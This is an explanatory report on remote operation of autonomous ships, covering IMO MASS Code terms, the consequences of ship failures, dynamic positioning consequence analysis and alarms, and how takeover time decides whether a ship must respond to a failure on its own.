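# Remote oversight of autonomous ships: what operators need to know about the consequences of a failure, and how to show it

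## Remote operation of ships and the failures that matter

Remote operation of a ship means running some or all of its functions from outside the ship, usually from a control room ashore. Autonomous operation means that equipment on board determines its own control actions, under specified conditions, without a person intervening. Many current projects combine the two, with software steering and a person ashore watching one or several ships and stepping in when something goes wrong. Shipowners are interested because seafarers are scarce and crews are expensive. In Man and Persson's *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries* (2026), one operator said onboard crew account for 50 to 60 percent of operating costs on short routes.

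Most of the vocabulary comes from the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (MASS Code), a non-mandatory code for cargo ships from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. The code has been in effect since 1 July 2026. IMO defines a maritime autonomous surface ship as one that can operate independently of human interaction "to a varying degree", so the term also covers ships with people on board. A remote operator is a qualified person who operates some or all of a ship's functions from a remote operations centre, a location away from the ship. Each ship has one responsible master at any given time, who may be ashore only if nobody is on board.

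### A shift ashore

In early 2026 a technician named Kenneth Vestly worked the first shift in which one person at Massterly, a Norwegian remote operations company, supervised three ships at once. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that the screens showed alarms, camera feeds and general arrangement drawings, which are plans of the ship's decks and compartments. Massterly is moving the chief engineer's job ashore. According to Kongsberg, the Norwegian manufacturer behind the system, the workstation lets that engineer monitor and control power management, ballast water and deck machinery. A navigator's workstation adds the radar picture and an electronic chart with the ship's position, its planned route and the traffic around it.

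Centres differ in how much of this they show an operator. Man and Persson visited one with up to 13 screens per workstation. By contrast, *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* (Krogness, 2026) describes a design from the European research project SEAMLESS that shows the crew ashore only the most critical information until a ship has trouble, then switches to a full overview of that ship.

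Operators ashore cannot directly hear, smell or feel what is happening on the ship. Engineers told Man and Persson that they notice developing faults by an odd sound or the smell of burning insulation, before any reading crosses an alarm threshold. Navigators feel the ship's motion in a swell and the vibration of the engines. Operators ashore get this information only if someone has installed sensors for it. The study draws on site visits and interviews with 44 maritime professionals, 17 of them engineers or technical experts. It is good evidence of what practitioners notice and worry about, but it does not measure how much later a person ashore would find the same fault.

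Steering a ship remotely by hand places different demands on an operator than supervising one. Bram and colleagues tried out manual control by blocking the view from a vessel's own bridge. The operator then had to manoeuvre to a person in the water using camera video with a partial view, laser-scanner (LIDAR) data laid over a chart, and the thruster controls, while talking by telephone to a deckhand. Because an operator working this way steers the ship directly, any delay in the link affects the steering. Remote pilotage specialists in Man and Persson's study suggested that delays beyond about one second may be unacceptable in time-critical manoeuvres. A supervisor sends fewer and less detailed commands. Nippon.com's *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation* describes how a shore centre in Japan transmits an updated route and the ship changes course while under way. A one-second delay hardly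 matters there, but the supervisor needs a correct understanding of a ship that another person or an automated system has been steering.

That understanding is usually called situation awareness, and IMO's definition has three levels. The operator perceives the surroundings and the condition of the ship's systems, comprehends what they mean, and projects their future status. When a generator stops, reading "generator 2 offline" is perception. Knowing that the other generator now carries the whole ship with nothing in reserve is comprehension. Projection, the hardest level to reach from a list of alarms, is seeing that a second stoppage in the harbour entrance would leave the ship without steering.

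It also depends on transparency, meaning how far a system shows what it has detected, why it chose its action and what it predicts will happen next. Man and Persson heard of incidents in which automated systems switched mode during critical approaches without an alarm, so the crew could only react.

### From a leaking pump to a drifting ship

The figures in this example are invented, but the sequence of events is ordinary. A small cargo ship has electric propulsion and two 800-kilowatt generators. At 12 knots, its propellers use 850 kilowatts, and its steering gear, pumps, computers and radios use another 150.

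A cooling pump on one generator starts to leak. This is a fault, which IMO defines as an abnormal condition that can cause an item to fail. The generator still delivers power, but later it overheats and its protection shuts it down. This is a failure, the loss of the ability to perform a specified function.

The ship needs 1,000 kilowatts, but its remaining generator can supply only 800. Unless the load drops within seconds, the generator may trip on overload and black out the ship. Automatic power management cuts propulsion power to 650 kilowatts. Because propulsion power rises roughly with the cube of speed, the ship slows only from 12 knots to about 11, which looks like a very small change on a screen ashore.

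Whether the ship may carry on depends on its operational envelope. The envelope describes the ship's capabilities and limits, including where it may sail, in what weather and traffic, and with which equipment out of action. If the envelope allows passage on one generator in the present conditions, the ship is in a degraded state, a departure from normal operation that it can still handle within its envelope. It has lost redundancy, the ability to keep or restore a function after a single failure. IMO gives loss of redundancy as an example of a condition that should raise an alert. An alert announces a condition that needs attention, and an alarm is the class of alert that needs attention immediately.

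The most developed thinking about lost redundancy comes from ships with dynamic positioning, which automatically control their thrusters to hold position and heading without anchors. Drilling ships and diving support vessels use it, often close to structures they must not touch. IMO's *Guidelines for Vessels and Units with Dynamic Positioning (DP) Systems* (2017) define the worst-case failure as the single fault that most reduces the ship's ability to hold position. More generally, it is the single failure, among those the design must survive, that leaves the ship least able to do its task. The guidelines also describe consequence analysis, which repeatedly calculates during operation whether the ship could still do its task after that failure.

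In the example, the worst single generator failure would originally have halved the ship's generating capacity, but with one generator already lost, it would leave the ship with none. In *Consequence analysis Class DP2 & DP3*, a drill from the International Marine Contractors Association (IMCA), crews discuss what a further loss of a thruster, generator or switchboard section would do once the warning is active.

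Now the wind rises past the limit for running on one generator. The ship can no longer stay within its envelope and should enter a fallback state, a predefined state such as holding position or anchoring. Holding position requires power, and anchoring requires water shallow enough for the anchor to reach the bottom and ground that will hold it. IMO therefore recommends that, depending on the risk assessment, a ship have more than one independent fallback state available at any time. The Code's use of the term is not fully consistent, since its chapter on system design also uses "fallback state" for running at reduced performance, which its chapter on definitions would class as a degraded state.

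If the second generator stops before the anchor is down, the ship drifts. It is then outside its envelope and not in a fallback state. IMO calls this an unsafe state, meaning one that could directly cause an accident. The only remaining options are contingency plans, such as calling a tug.

The time left to respond depends on where the ship is. A ship that loses power and drifts at 2 knots towards a reef one nautical mile away will strike it in 30 minutes. If anchoring takes ten minutes, the response deadline, the latest moment at which an action can still prevent the harm, comes 20 minutes after the blackout. The takeover time, which runs from the alert until the operator understands the situation and has effective control, must fit within those 20 minutes. If the same ship were 200 metres from a harbour wall, it would strike in a little over three minutes, so the deadline for anchoring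 would have passed before the power failed.

### The failures and what they can lead to

Six kinds of failure account for most of what a remote operator has to fear.

| Failure | Immediate effect | What it can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Propulsion | The ship slows, and the rudder loses force as the flow of water past it weakens | Drifting onto a shore, a structure or another ship; heavy rolling if the ship lies side-on to the waves |
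| Steering | The rudder stays at its last angle or swings to one side | A turn out of the channel or across another ship's path |
| Electrical power | Electric propulsion, steering, sensors and radio stop together, except for what backup supplies can carry | Drifting, with little or no picture ashore |
| Sensors | Data on position, traffic or machinery go missing or go wrong | Grounding away from the planned track, collision with an undetected boat, a fire that nobody notices |
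| Communication link | The ship carries on, but the operator loses sight and control of it | Little, if the ship can proceed or stop safely alone; loss of control, if a person was steering by hand |
| Navigation software | The program stops, or continues with a wrong decision | A missed avoiding manoeuvre, a route over shallow water |

Power deserves particular attention because propulsion, steering and communication all depend on it. A risk assessment that considers these systems one at a time will miss a blackout that disables all three, so IMO recommends that designers consider foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, as well as single failures. A fire in a compartment that several systems depend on is another such event. Blackouts are also hard to interpret remotely. Engineers on one hybrid ferry told Man and Persson that blackouts set off hundreds of alarms at once.

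Sensor failures are harder to notice. A dead camera is obvious, but a position signal that is wrong by 300 metres looks the same as a correct one. The dynamic positioning guidelines define a hidden failure as one that is not immediately evident to operations or maintenance staff, such as a standby generator that will not start when called on. Failed sensors can also cause false alarms. Engineers on another ferry estimated that nearly half of all their alarms were false, mostly because of failed battery sensors. An operator who has dismissed many false alarms is less likely to recognise a real one.

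The link is the only item on the list that a conventional ship does not depend on for control. Man and Persson saw a connection drop during one of their site visits. Under the MASS Code, connectivity should keep its full capacity after any single failure in the system, machinery should tolerate a lost link, and the ship should enter a fallback state when necessary. The consequences of a lost link therefore depend mainly on what the ship can do alone. For navigation software, IMO recommends that the ship remain safe to operate "by alternative means" if the system fails. This helps when a program stops, but if the program keeps running and makes a wrong decision, somebody has to notice the error before switching to the alternative.

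The last column of the table uses "can" because the consequence of a failure also depends on the ship's situation. A rudder that jams at a moderate angle, for example, puts the ship into a steady turn. In mid-ocean, with no other ship near, the ship circles and arrives late. In the middle of a channel 300 metres wide, at 10 knots and with a turning radius of 400 metres, it reaches the bank in about a minute. An alarm that reads "steering gear failure" is accurate in both places but does not show the operator which consequence to expect. IMO recommends that alerts give operators enough information to understand the consequences of a situation, which for a moving ship means combining the state of the machinery with position, depth, traffic and weather.

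### How far deployment has come

A 2026 study in South Korea is based on that dependence on place. On 16 June, MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) reported an agreement between Polaris Shipping, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, its navigation-software affiliate Avikus and the American classification society ABS, which checks ships against technical standards. They are studying how to leave the bridge of a very large ore carrier empty under defined low-risk conditions, such as open-ocean passage. The ship can carry 325,000 tonnes and, according to The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* (2026), spends much of its working life far from land in light traffic.

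Polaris will use its own operating data, including measured crew response times, to set the boundary between manned and unmanned conditions. Response times matter because the safety of an empty bridge depends on how quickly someone can return to it and understand what is happening. Avikus will specify the navigation system, Hyundai will work out the changes to the ship, and ABS will independently review safety and regulatory gaps. The project is a concept study that will end in a technical publication, and it does not propose leaving the bridge unmanned for the whole voyage.

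Japan has gone further in commercial service. Four ships passed government inspection as autonomous vessels between December 2025 and March 2026, according to The Nippon Foundation's *World's 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026): a passenger ferry, two container ships and a roll-on/roll-off cargo ship. They operate at "Level 4", a term borrowed from cars for navigation without human intervention in a designated area under certain conditions. Two shore centres, one in a trailer that can be towed away from a natural disaster, support several ships at the same time. Three of the four are existing ships with new equipment, and the largest, at 11,413 gross tons, works a route that the foundation describes as known for thick fog and heavy fishing traffic. The foundation and its partners still speak of lighter workloads for crews, so navigation without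 human intervention does not necessarily mean that no one is aboard.

The Norwegian ships are in a similar position. In July 2025 Massterly received approval to operate one vessel from shore, and that October it received approval for two per operator. It began its three-ship trial in February 2026 with bridge crews still aboard. According to Kongsberg, the container ship Yara Birkeland started with a crew of five and had three by 2024. Krogness reports that the electric cargo vessel Marit, built to cross the Oslofjord with nobody on board, still carried two people in July 2026 while awaiting final approval.

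Vessels with no one aboard are mostly small. Reach Remote 1, for example, is a 24-metre craft for mapping and inspecting the seabed. Ocean Infinity, a marine survey company, runs several crewless surveillance vessels in the Middle East from one control centre. Its executive Haagensen writes in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People* (2026) that immediate physical intervention is not always possible on such vessels, so recovery must be designed in advance. On the crewed cargo ships in Norway, someone can still walk to the engine room, so their record so far is weak evidence of how a remote operator would cope alone with a serious failure on a large ship.

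There are three main views on how to prepare for that case. The first is that the ship's systems should calculate the consequences of the worst-case failure and warn the operator before anything fails, while the plan is still easy to change. The second is that the ship should respond to the failure on its own, because a person ashore may not understand the situation in time to respond. The third is that a person should still make the decision, because the right response depends on circumstances that designers cannot fully foresee and because someone must answer for the result.

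## The case for warning operators before anything fails

Warning the operator in advance is long-standing practice on ships with dynamic positioning. A consequence analysis triggers an alarm if the ship could not hold its position after its worst-case failure, even if every machine on board is still working. The classification societies Lloyd's Register and DNV put this analysis into their rules in the 1980s, according to Paul Kerr's *DP Consequence Analysis Should Become Less Useless* (2024), a critical article by an electrical engineer. IMO followed in 1994.

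Supply vessels use dynamic positioning to hold their place while unloading cargo beside oil platforms, where drifting a few metres can cause a collision. Riviera's *Energy companies respond to vessel incidents and DP failures* reports that the supply vessel Sjoborg struck Equinor's Statfjord A platform in Norway during such work.

The person who receives the alarm is normally on board, with a good view of the ship's sides and surroundings, but that may change. In June 2025 the trade magazine Offshore (2025) reported that Kongsberg Maritime and four other Norwegian companies would test dynamic positioning from shore on the offshore vessel Normand Sentinel.

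### Equipment classes and the worst-case failure

IMO sorts dynamic positioning systems into three equipment classes by the consequences of a single fault. A class 1 ship may lose position after a single fault. A class 2 ship must keep position and heading after a fault in any active component, such as a generator, thruster, switchboard or communication network. Pipes and cables count too if their failure would immediately affect position, or if their protection is not properly documented. A class 3 ship must also survive the failure of any static component, and a fire or flood that destroys everything in one compartment, so its duplicate equipment must be in separate compartments. For classes 2 and 3, a single mistaken action by a person counts as a fault if it is reasonably probable. The shipping company and its customer normally agree on the class for each job after analysing the consequences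 of losing position.

IMO's *Guidelines for Vessels with Dynamic Positioning Systems* (1994) recommend using the definitions of these classes to work out the worst-case failure, which then serves as the criterion for the consequence analysis behind the warning. The 2017 guidelines keep this rule and extend it to heading as well as position. They also set explicit limits on how far the ship may move after the worst-case failure, where the 1994 text said there should be no "significant loss of position".

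Both versions expect crews to operate class 2 and 3 ships so that the worst-case failure could happen at any time without breaking the limit. A certificate alone therefore doesn't ensure that a ship is protected. In weather too strong for the thrusters that would still work after the failure, a class 2 ship no longer has the protection its class implies, although nothing on board has changed.

The worst-case failure is identified through a failure modes and effects analysis, a study of how each component can fail and what would follow. IMCA's *DP Event Bulletin 01/23* (2023) describes a supply vessel whose machinery formed two redundancy groups, sets of equipment that a single failure can disable together. Each group had two generators and two azimuth thrusters, which swivel to push in any direction. In the vessel's analysis, the worst case was the loss of one switchboard, because the vessel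 would also lose two generators, one forward thruster and one aft thruster.

A statement like that is true only for a particular set-up of the power plant. If the crew connects the two switchboards, a fault on one may spread to the other. The Marine Technology Society's *DP Operations Guidance Part 1* (2021) uses the term "critical activity mode" for the configuration in which a ship performs as its class is meant to guarantee.

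### The calculation

The software first needs to estimate the load, the combined push of wind, waves and current. Sensors measure the wind, but most systems do not measure waves or current, so the software infers their force from the thrust already in use. This works because a ship that stays still must on average be pushing back as hard as the wind and sea push it. IMCA's *DP Consequence Analysis* (2022), an information note for crews, says the software should use average thrust and power and filter out brief effects, so that one gust does not set off the alarm.

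The load consists of a force along the ship, a force across it and a turning moment. The software removes one redundancy group, including all its thrusters and generators, from the calculation and tests whether the remaining thrusters can produce all three at once with the power that is left. It then restores that group, removes the next and repeats the test. If the remaining thrusters fall short in any case, the ship would lose position or heading after that failure, and the software should warn the operator. IMO adds that the thrust figures should allow for interference, since the wash from one thruster can reduce the thrust of another.

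Suppose wind and waves push a ship sideways with 300 kilonewtons (kN), and each of its two redundancy groups can supply 250 kN of thrust. (The figures in this example are invented.) The ship is holding position with 60 percent of its total 500 kN, and no equipment has failed. But if one group failed, the remaining 250 kN could not hold the ship against the 300 kN load, so the warning sounds.

A shortfall of 50 kN moves a ship quickly. It would accelerate a ship with a mass of 5,000 tonnes, including the water that moves with it, at 0.01 metres per second squared. Ignoring water resistance, the ship would drift 4.5 metres in the first 30 seconds and 18 metres in the first minute.

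Generator power can also be a limit. If the surviving generators could drive the thrusters to no more than 200 kN, then 200 kN is the figure to compare with the load. The ship can also lose its heading even when it has enough thrust. A group with all its thrusters at the bow might push hard enough sideways and still let the stern swing round.

The warning can also appear after a small change in the weather, because wind force grows with the square of wind speed. If a 30-knot wind alone caused the 300 kN load, the load would exceed 250 kN at just over 27 knots, so the ship would pass the test at 27 knots and fail it at 28.

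### What the operator should do

IMO says that class 2 and 3 operations should end once a failure covered by the ship's class would leave it unable to keep position. The decision should allow for worsening weather and the time needed to stop work safely. A supply vessel may only need to disconnect a hose, while a diving vessel has to recover its divers. For operations that take long to stop, the software should also simulate the thrust and power that would remain after the failure. In the 1994 guidelines, this simulation was based on a weather trend that the operator entered by hand.

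The safest response in the example is to stop the work and move away. If there is time, the operator can first try turning the bow into the weather, which exposes less of the hull. If that cuts the load to 200 kN, either group could carry it alone and the warning would clear. Starting another generator helps if power is the limit.

Extra thrust has to be added to both groups of thrusters. Adding a 60 kN thruster to only one group raises the total to 560 kN, but if that group fails, the other still provides 250 kN of the 300 kN needed.

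An early warning lets the operator turn, finish a lift or leave under control while the ship still has its full 500 kN. Once a group has failed, only 250 kN is left, the ship is already moving towards the platform, and the screen may be full of alarms. With a warning, the operator can decide before the failure, when speed matters less. This helps operators ashore, who may first have to work out what the ship is doing.

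IMCA (2023) describes a supply vessel that was working cargo beside a fixed structure when a power supply in its energy storage system failed. The vessel kept its position because it was operating in conditions it could withstand after its worst-case failure. IMCA advised other crews, "Do not wait until the Consequence Analysis alarm has activated", since a partial blackout can happen at any time.

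IMCA's *DPE 02 24* (2024) describes a case with a worse outcome, in which a supply vessel lay alongside a pipe-laying ship. Gusts of around 40 knots made the pipe-layer's thrusters work harder, and their wash pushed the supply vessel out of position. The failure of one of its azimuth thrusters contributed. Alarms indicated that the vessel was outside its operating limits, but nobody stopped the job.

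Nobody had written operating guidelines for ship-to-ship cargo work either. Activity-specific operating guidelines set weather and equipment limits for one job at one location, and IMCA recommends them because they let people agree, before the work starts, when to stop. Stopping is expensive. *Risk Analysis of DP Incidents during Drilling Operations* (Sanchez-Varela, Boullosa-Falces and colleagues, 2021) gives a mean rate of about $279,000 a day for drilling units, calculated from 2012 to 2015 market reports. An operator who alone has to justify that cost because something might fail is under pressure to continue.

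How the ship leaves also matters. IMCA describes an operator who switched off automatic positioning to steer out of a platform's 500-metre zone, lost position and hit the platform. IMCA concluded that the ship could have moved away unharmed under automatic control. The ship's manual did not cover what to do after a major component failure or how changing control mode would affect position keeping.

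### The drill and the delay

The IMCA drill lets crews see the warning and then the failure it warns of. The crew turns the ship side-on to the weather so that holding position takes more than one generator's power. They also prevent standby generators from starting automatically. They then switch off bow thrusters until only one is left, wait for the warning, and switch off the last one to see how the ship moves. They repeat this at the stern.

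Next they switch off the thrusters of a whole redundancy group. In the last part, on ships with several generators in a group, they shut down generators until the ship drifts, and should see that the system prioritises heading when power runs short. The discussion afterwards covers whether it is acceptable to keep working with the alarm active, and whether the operator should cancel it.

Crews wait at least three to four minutes for each warning. IMCA explains that many systems start a timer when the calculation first fails and reset it if the ship comes back within limits. DNV recommends three periods of one minute before the alarm. The manufacturer's engineer can change the setting. The timer prevents nuisance alarms when the load hovers around the limit, which is useful on ships where crews have learned to dismiss false alarms. But an alarm that comes and goes still means the ship is outside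 its limit for the worst-case failure.

The consequence analysis usually lags by 5 to 15 minutes, according to Kerr. This delay matters little when the wind builds over an afternoon. But when a thruster fails and removes the ship's reserve at once, the ship has no protection against a second failure, and the analysis does not yet show this. Kerr argues that an alert operator would notice the lost thruster immediately. That is a fair point about someone watching one ship, but someone supervising three is more likely to miss the failure and so needs a prompt warning more.

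The alarm can also come too late to be useful. IMCA has received reports of ships that lost position in a train of large waves before the consequence analysis alarm went off, and of others where many other alarms had already shown that the system was near its limit. The analysis typically gives no earlier warning, so the ship goes directly from no consequence alarm to a condition where it may not survive the next failure. IMCA therefore advises against relying on the analysis alone to decide when to stop.

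Drilling rigs have a separate warning based on the rig's actual position. Sanchez-Varela and colleagues explain that the crew draws circles around the point above the well. The crew prepares to disconnect the riser, the pipe between rig and seabed, when the rig crosses the yellow circle, and disconnects it when the rig crosses the red one. Some researchers set the circles where the riser would lean by 3 and 5 degrees. The warning works whatever caused the rig to drift, but it comes only after the drift has begun.

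### A single worst case

The IMO defines one worst-case failure per ship, and the manufacturer's engineer configures the software to match it. Kerr argues that a ship has several worst-case failures, because its control systems have different internal weaknesses, and that many design studies misidentify the worst one. If the study is wrong, the software will correctly calculate the consequences of a lesser failure, and the operator can't see on the screen that a worse one is possible.

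A fault in shared control or power management could limit thrusters in both groups at once, and removing one group at a time would not test for this. IMCA's *DP Event Bulletin 01-24* (2024) describes a failure in which thrusters automatically cut back because the electrical frequency had dropped. Their usable thrust then depended on the state of the power supply as well as which thrusters were connected.

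The usual reply is that no one should rely on the calculation alone. IMO calls for trials that confirm the failure study when the ship enters service, followed by annual tests and a complete test at least every five years. In July 2025, IMCA (2025) announced joint guidance with the Marine Technology Society and an oil companies' forum on how to verify that a ship survives any single fault. Better verification makes the software more likely to test the right case, but it does not help when the ship's set-up on the day differs from the one in the study.

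### Why equal thrust is not enough

Under both versions of the guidelines, the remaining thrusters must be able to produce the force and moment the ship needed before the failure. Kerr considers this slightly wrong because thrusters take time to turn and speed up, and meanwhile the ship starts to move. Stopping it and bringing it back takes more force than holding it still did.

With a load of 240 kN, each group on the example ship supplies 120 kN, and the ship passes the test because either group could supply 250 kN. If one group fails, the other needs ten seconds to raise its thrust from 120 to 240 kN. By then the ship is moving at 0.12 metres per second, and the remaining group has only 10 kN to spare for stopping it. Ignoring water resistance, the ship takes about another minute to stop, roughly four and a half metres from where it started. At a load of 200 kN, with 50 kN to spare, it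 would stop within about a metre and a half.

Kerr's remedy is a dynamic margin, which is thrust that the surviving group keeps in reserve for recovery. If a ship runs two equal groups at 40 percent each and one fails, the other must run at 80 percent. That leaves a margin of 20 percent, which Kerr says is too little for most ships. Some need to keep each group at 30 percent, which leaves a margin of 40 percent. The table applies these figures to the example ship.

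| Load | Thrust in use before the failure | Demand on the surviving group | No margin | 20 percent margin | 40 percent margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 kN | 28% | 56% | No warning | No warning | No warning |
| 180 kN | 36% | 72% | No warning | No warning | Warning |
| 220 kN | 44% | 88% | No warning | Warning | Warning |
| 300 kN | 60% | 120% | Warning | Warning | Warning |

With a 40 percent margin, the warning would begin at 150 kN instead of 250. If wind alone caused the load, it would begin at a wind speed of about 21 knots instead of 27. Some capability studies already reserve some thrust. One described in Oilfield Technology's *Stopping time* reserved 15 percent for dynamic forces, less than Kerr thinks any ordinary ship needs. Kerr's figures come from professional experience, and the right margin differs from ship to ship, so each vessel's margin has to come from simulating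 and testing that vessel.

In *Dynamic consequence analysis of marine electric power plant in dynamic positioning*, Bø, Johansen and colleagues (2016) proposed simulating the ship's movement after each fault. They found that the static method, which only compares forces, can be too optimistic in some configurations. They simulated a drilling rig with three switchboards and four generators running, two of them on the first switchboard. With all three switchboards connected, losing the first let the rig drift 4.6 metres. Its limit was 3 metres, of which about 1.2 had to be kept free for wave motion. When the first switchboard ran separately from the other two, the rig drifted only 0.7 metres.

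The rig returned to its position both times, so comparing the forces before and after the fault would not reveal the difference. The difference arose because diesel engines can only raise their output gradually. With the switchboards connected, the generators shared the load equally, so the pair that failed had been carrying half of it. With the first switchboard separate, the surviving pair had already been carrying more of the load and had less output to add after the fault.

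Some newer class rules allow ships to count standby generators, but in simulations that did not rely on them, drift during recovery was seldom a problem. Another way of managing power after the fault reduced the drift from 4.6 metres to 0.9 but raised the risk of blackout. The simulation must therefore closely match the real ship's recovery settings. It must also run much faster than real time, or its result will be out of date when it arrives. It is harder to tell whether such simulation can work for a ship under way, with traffic and shallow water around it.

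### Reserves that may not be there

The calculation assumes full power from equipment that the ship may not have run at full power for months. At a load of 240 kN, the example ship runs its thrusters at 48 percent. If worn or overheating parts limit each group to 90 percent, the group left after a failure could supply only 225 kN, and the ship would lose position. The software would give no warning beforehand because its calculation would still use 250 kN. IMO's definition of a hidden failure includes this kind of missing capacity.

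For classes 2 and 3, IMO recommends monitoring any device whose hidden failure would remove redundancy. Tests at high load can expose other hidden failures. Where class rules let the analysis count standby generators, a cautious analysis assumes that one of them will fail to connect. These measures reduce the risk from hidden failures, but no monitoring system covers faults that its designers did not think of.

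Time also matters when a ship relies on batteries. The 2017 guidelines allow the analysis to count stored energy if the ship can measure it reliably. A battery holding 500 kilowatt-hours can cover a shortfall of 1,000 kilowatts for half an hour. If stopping the work takes 45 minutes, the ship is not protected, even though it has enough power at the moment of failure. The operator therefore needs to know how long stopping takes as well as the battery's charge. DNV GL's *Safe termination of DP operations using battery hybrid DP systems* (2019) sets out a method for estimating that time.

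Progress on the warning itself has been slow. Kerr traces published complaints back to a 1997 conference paper, and says a recent paper by Equinor prompted talk of a joint industry project. Kerr expects only partial reform, because a realistic analysis costs more and would show some owners that their ships' safe weather limits are lower than they believed. The related task of calculating a ship's capability before a job has progressed further. Nearly 20 companies helped develop DNV's *DP capability standard*, released in 2016, which offers three levels of assessment.

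### The incident record

IMCA's *News in brief from the DP Committee* lists 227 reports for part of 2025. Of these, 67 were incidents (IMCA's term for a loss of position or heading), 119 were undesired events and 40 were observations. The industry reported 125 events in 2019, including 19 incidents, and 177 in 2023, according to IMCA's *Event analysis reveals common causes of DP failure* (2024).

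These numbers cannot show whether dynamic positioning is becoming safer, because they depend on companies' willingness to report. OE Digital's *DP incidents still under-reported* raised this problem with the 2014 figures. In its review of 2024, IMCA found that the share of reports involving a loss of position seemed to be falling, though it was still higher than before the pandemic. The figures also leave out occasions when a crew heeded a warning, stopped work and had nothing to report. The case for early warning therefore rests mainly on the mechanics and on individual events, such as the one in which the supply vessel kept its position.

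The causes are more informative. In the 2025 figures, 120 of the 222 reports with a listed main cause involved thrusters, power or electrical systems, all of which consequence analysis examines. Sanchez-Varela and colleagues reached a compatible result for 79 drilling incidents from 2007 to 2015. When they combined how often each cause occurred with how far the rig moved, power and environmental causes carried the highest risk.

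Another 72 of the 2025 reports involved computers, position references or sensors. *An investigation and statistical analysis into the incidents and failures* (Olubitan, Loughney and colleagues, 2018) also identifies position reference failure as one of the primary causes of lost position. A ship with ample thrust can still leave its position because its control system has incorrect position data. In one case from *Switching to manual mode caused loss of position*, in IMCA's October 2026 bulletin, the problem was connected with calibrating a motion sensor. The control system's attitude reference degraded, and off-position warnings followed shortly afterwards. Comparing thrust with load would not have predicted this failure.

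## The case for letting the ship respond by itself

Advance warnings cover only failures that somebody has modelled. When a motion sensor gives the control system wrong readings, or a switchboard fails in a way the failure study did not cover, the first sign may be that the ship is already moving. According to the second view, the ship should then respond without waiting for the operator.

Ships already respond automatically to failures in individual machines. A power management system cuts propulsion within seconds to save the last generator, because no engineer could react that fast. Supporters of automatic response would extend this to the whole ship, so that it would slow down, turn away, hold position or anchor before anyone ashore had taken control.

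Those who favour letting the ship respond by itself argue mainly that an operator may not have enough time. A ship that loses power near a harbour wall may have only a few minutes, and the operator would spend some of them finding out what had happened. The operator may also be busy with another ship. *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS* (Øie, 2020), prepared for the European Maritime Safety Agency, examines a concept in which one bridge operator and one engine operator ashore run three identical ships.

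If the link fails, the ship's requests for help will go unanswered and the automation will have to find a solution, as Porathe (2023) points out in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*. The link can also be working but untrustworthy, for example when intruders have compromised the remote operations centre. The ship then has to stop following commands from the people who normally supervise it. IMO recommends that it enter a fallback state until it has secure communications with a secure centre, unless someone can take control from another location.

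### When a design can rely on the operator

A design can rely on an operator only if the maximum takeover time is shorter than the time left until the response deadline. Otherwise the ship must act before the operator takes over.

This rule comes from research on how to divide responsibility between automation and people. In *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023) write it as TDL > TMR, using two quantities they had introduced with Nordahl a year earlier. TMR, the maximum response time, is the longest an operator needs to understand the situation well enough to control the ship safely. TDL, the minimum deadline, is the shortest time ahead for which the automation can reliably predict that it will not need the operator.

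In their example, a crew sleeps during a night passage across the ocean and needs up to 20 minutes to take over. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the ship's radar reliably detects other ships at 15 nautical miles, and any avoiding turn must begin five minutes before the ships would meet. If another ship approaches at a combined speed of 30 knots, they would meet in 30 minutes, which leaves 25 minutes to take over, so the crew can sleep. At a combined speed of 40 knots, the crew would have only 17.5 minutes, so either someone must stay awake or the ship must be able to make the turn itself.

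Rødseth and Wennersberg use the rule to define three ways of working. Outside the automation's design limits, the operator is in control and must be able to intervene immediately. Within those limits but without a reliable forecast, the automation can steer but the operator must keep watching. The operator is free to do something else only when the forecast is longer than the maximum response time. They call this condition constrained autonomy, because the automation stays within the part of its design limits where it can still hand over in time. These handovers are a planned part of the operational envelope, which in their account covers the combined abilities of the automation and the people.

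The rule is harder to apply to sudden failures because nothing reliably forecasts a short circuit, whereas radar can detect a ship half an hour away. Without a warning, the ship has to keep itself safe after the failure for at least the maximum takeover time. A consequence analysis could help by checking whether the remaining equipment can do that.

The maximum also depends on how many ships the operator oversees. Suppose an operator needs two minutes to understand a problem and six to deal with it. If three ships in the same storm raise alerts together and the operator handles them one at a time, the operator takes control of the first after two minutes, the second after ten and the third after 18. A design that assumed the operator would take control of each ship within two minutes would fail on the second. IMO recommends that stations showing alerts for several ships be able to pass selected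 ships to another station, and that abnormal conditions affecting more than one ship count as alarms.

Rødseth and Wennersberg think a remote operator very likely needs less than a minute to respond, but they rely partly on an experiment with car drivers. Porathe expects it to take minutes if the operator has been busy with another ship. Porathe also proposes operator readiness levels, which the automation would use to adjust its behaviour to how quickly an operator can respond at a given time.

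### How a fallback state works

Under the MASS Code, one system can exceed its design limits without triggering a fallback state, as long as the ship as a whole stays within its operational envelope. Designers should set the conditions for entering a fallback state in advance for each phase of the voyage, since a response that suits the open sea may be dangerous in a harbour entrance.

IMO uses the term "fallback response" for the actions that bring a ship into a fallback state, keep it there safely and recover it from that state. These actions should also be set in advance and be testable. Designers should assess the risks of each state and show that it prevents the situation from getting worse. If the assessment calls for several independent states, and the ship tries them in a set order, its official record should give that order.

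The ship should notify remote operators and any crew when it is entering or in a fallback state. It should also raise an alert if it detects that it needs a fallback state, and if it cannot enter one. That last alert is probably the most urgent, because it means the automatic response has failed.

A ship in a fallback state should avoid harming people, other ships, infrastructure or the sea. Its machinery must be able to support that state, and either the ship or a remote operator should be able to activate the anchoring equipment. The aim is to return the ship to its envelope and restore normal operation. If the fallback states can't handle the situation, contingency plans apply.

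For a ferry that loses its link in a fjord, a plan might look like this:

1. If the link is down for 60 seconds, the ferry slows and moves to a preselected area clear of traffic, where it holds position.
2. If the wind exceeds what its thrusters can resist, it goes to a charted anchorage and anchors.
3. If the anchor drags, the contingency plan starts, with a call for a tug and a radio warning to nearby ships.
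4. If the link returns and stays up for ten minutes, an operator checks the ferry's condition and the traffic before it resumes its route.

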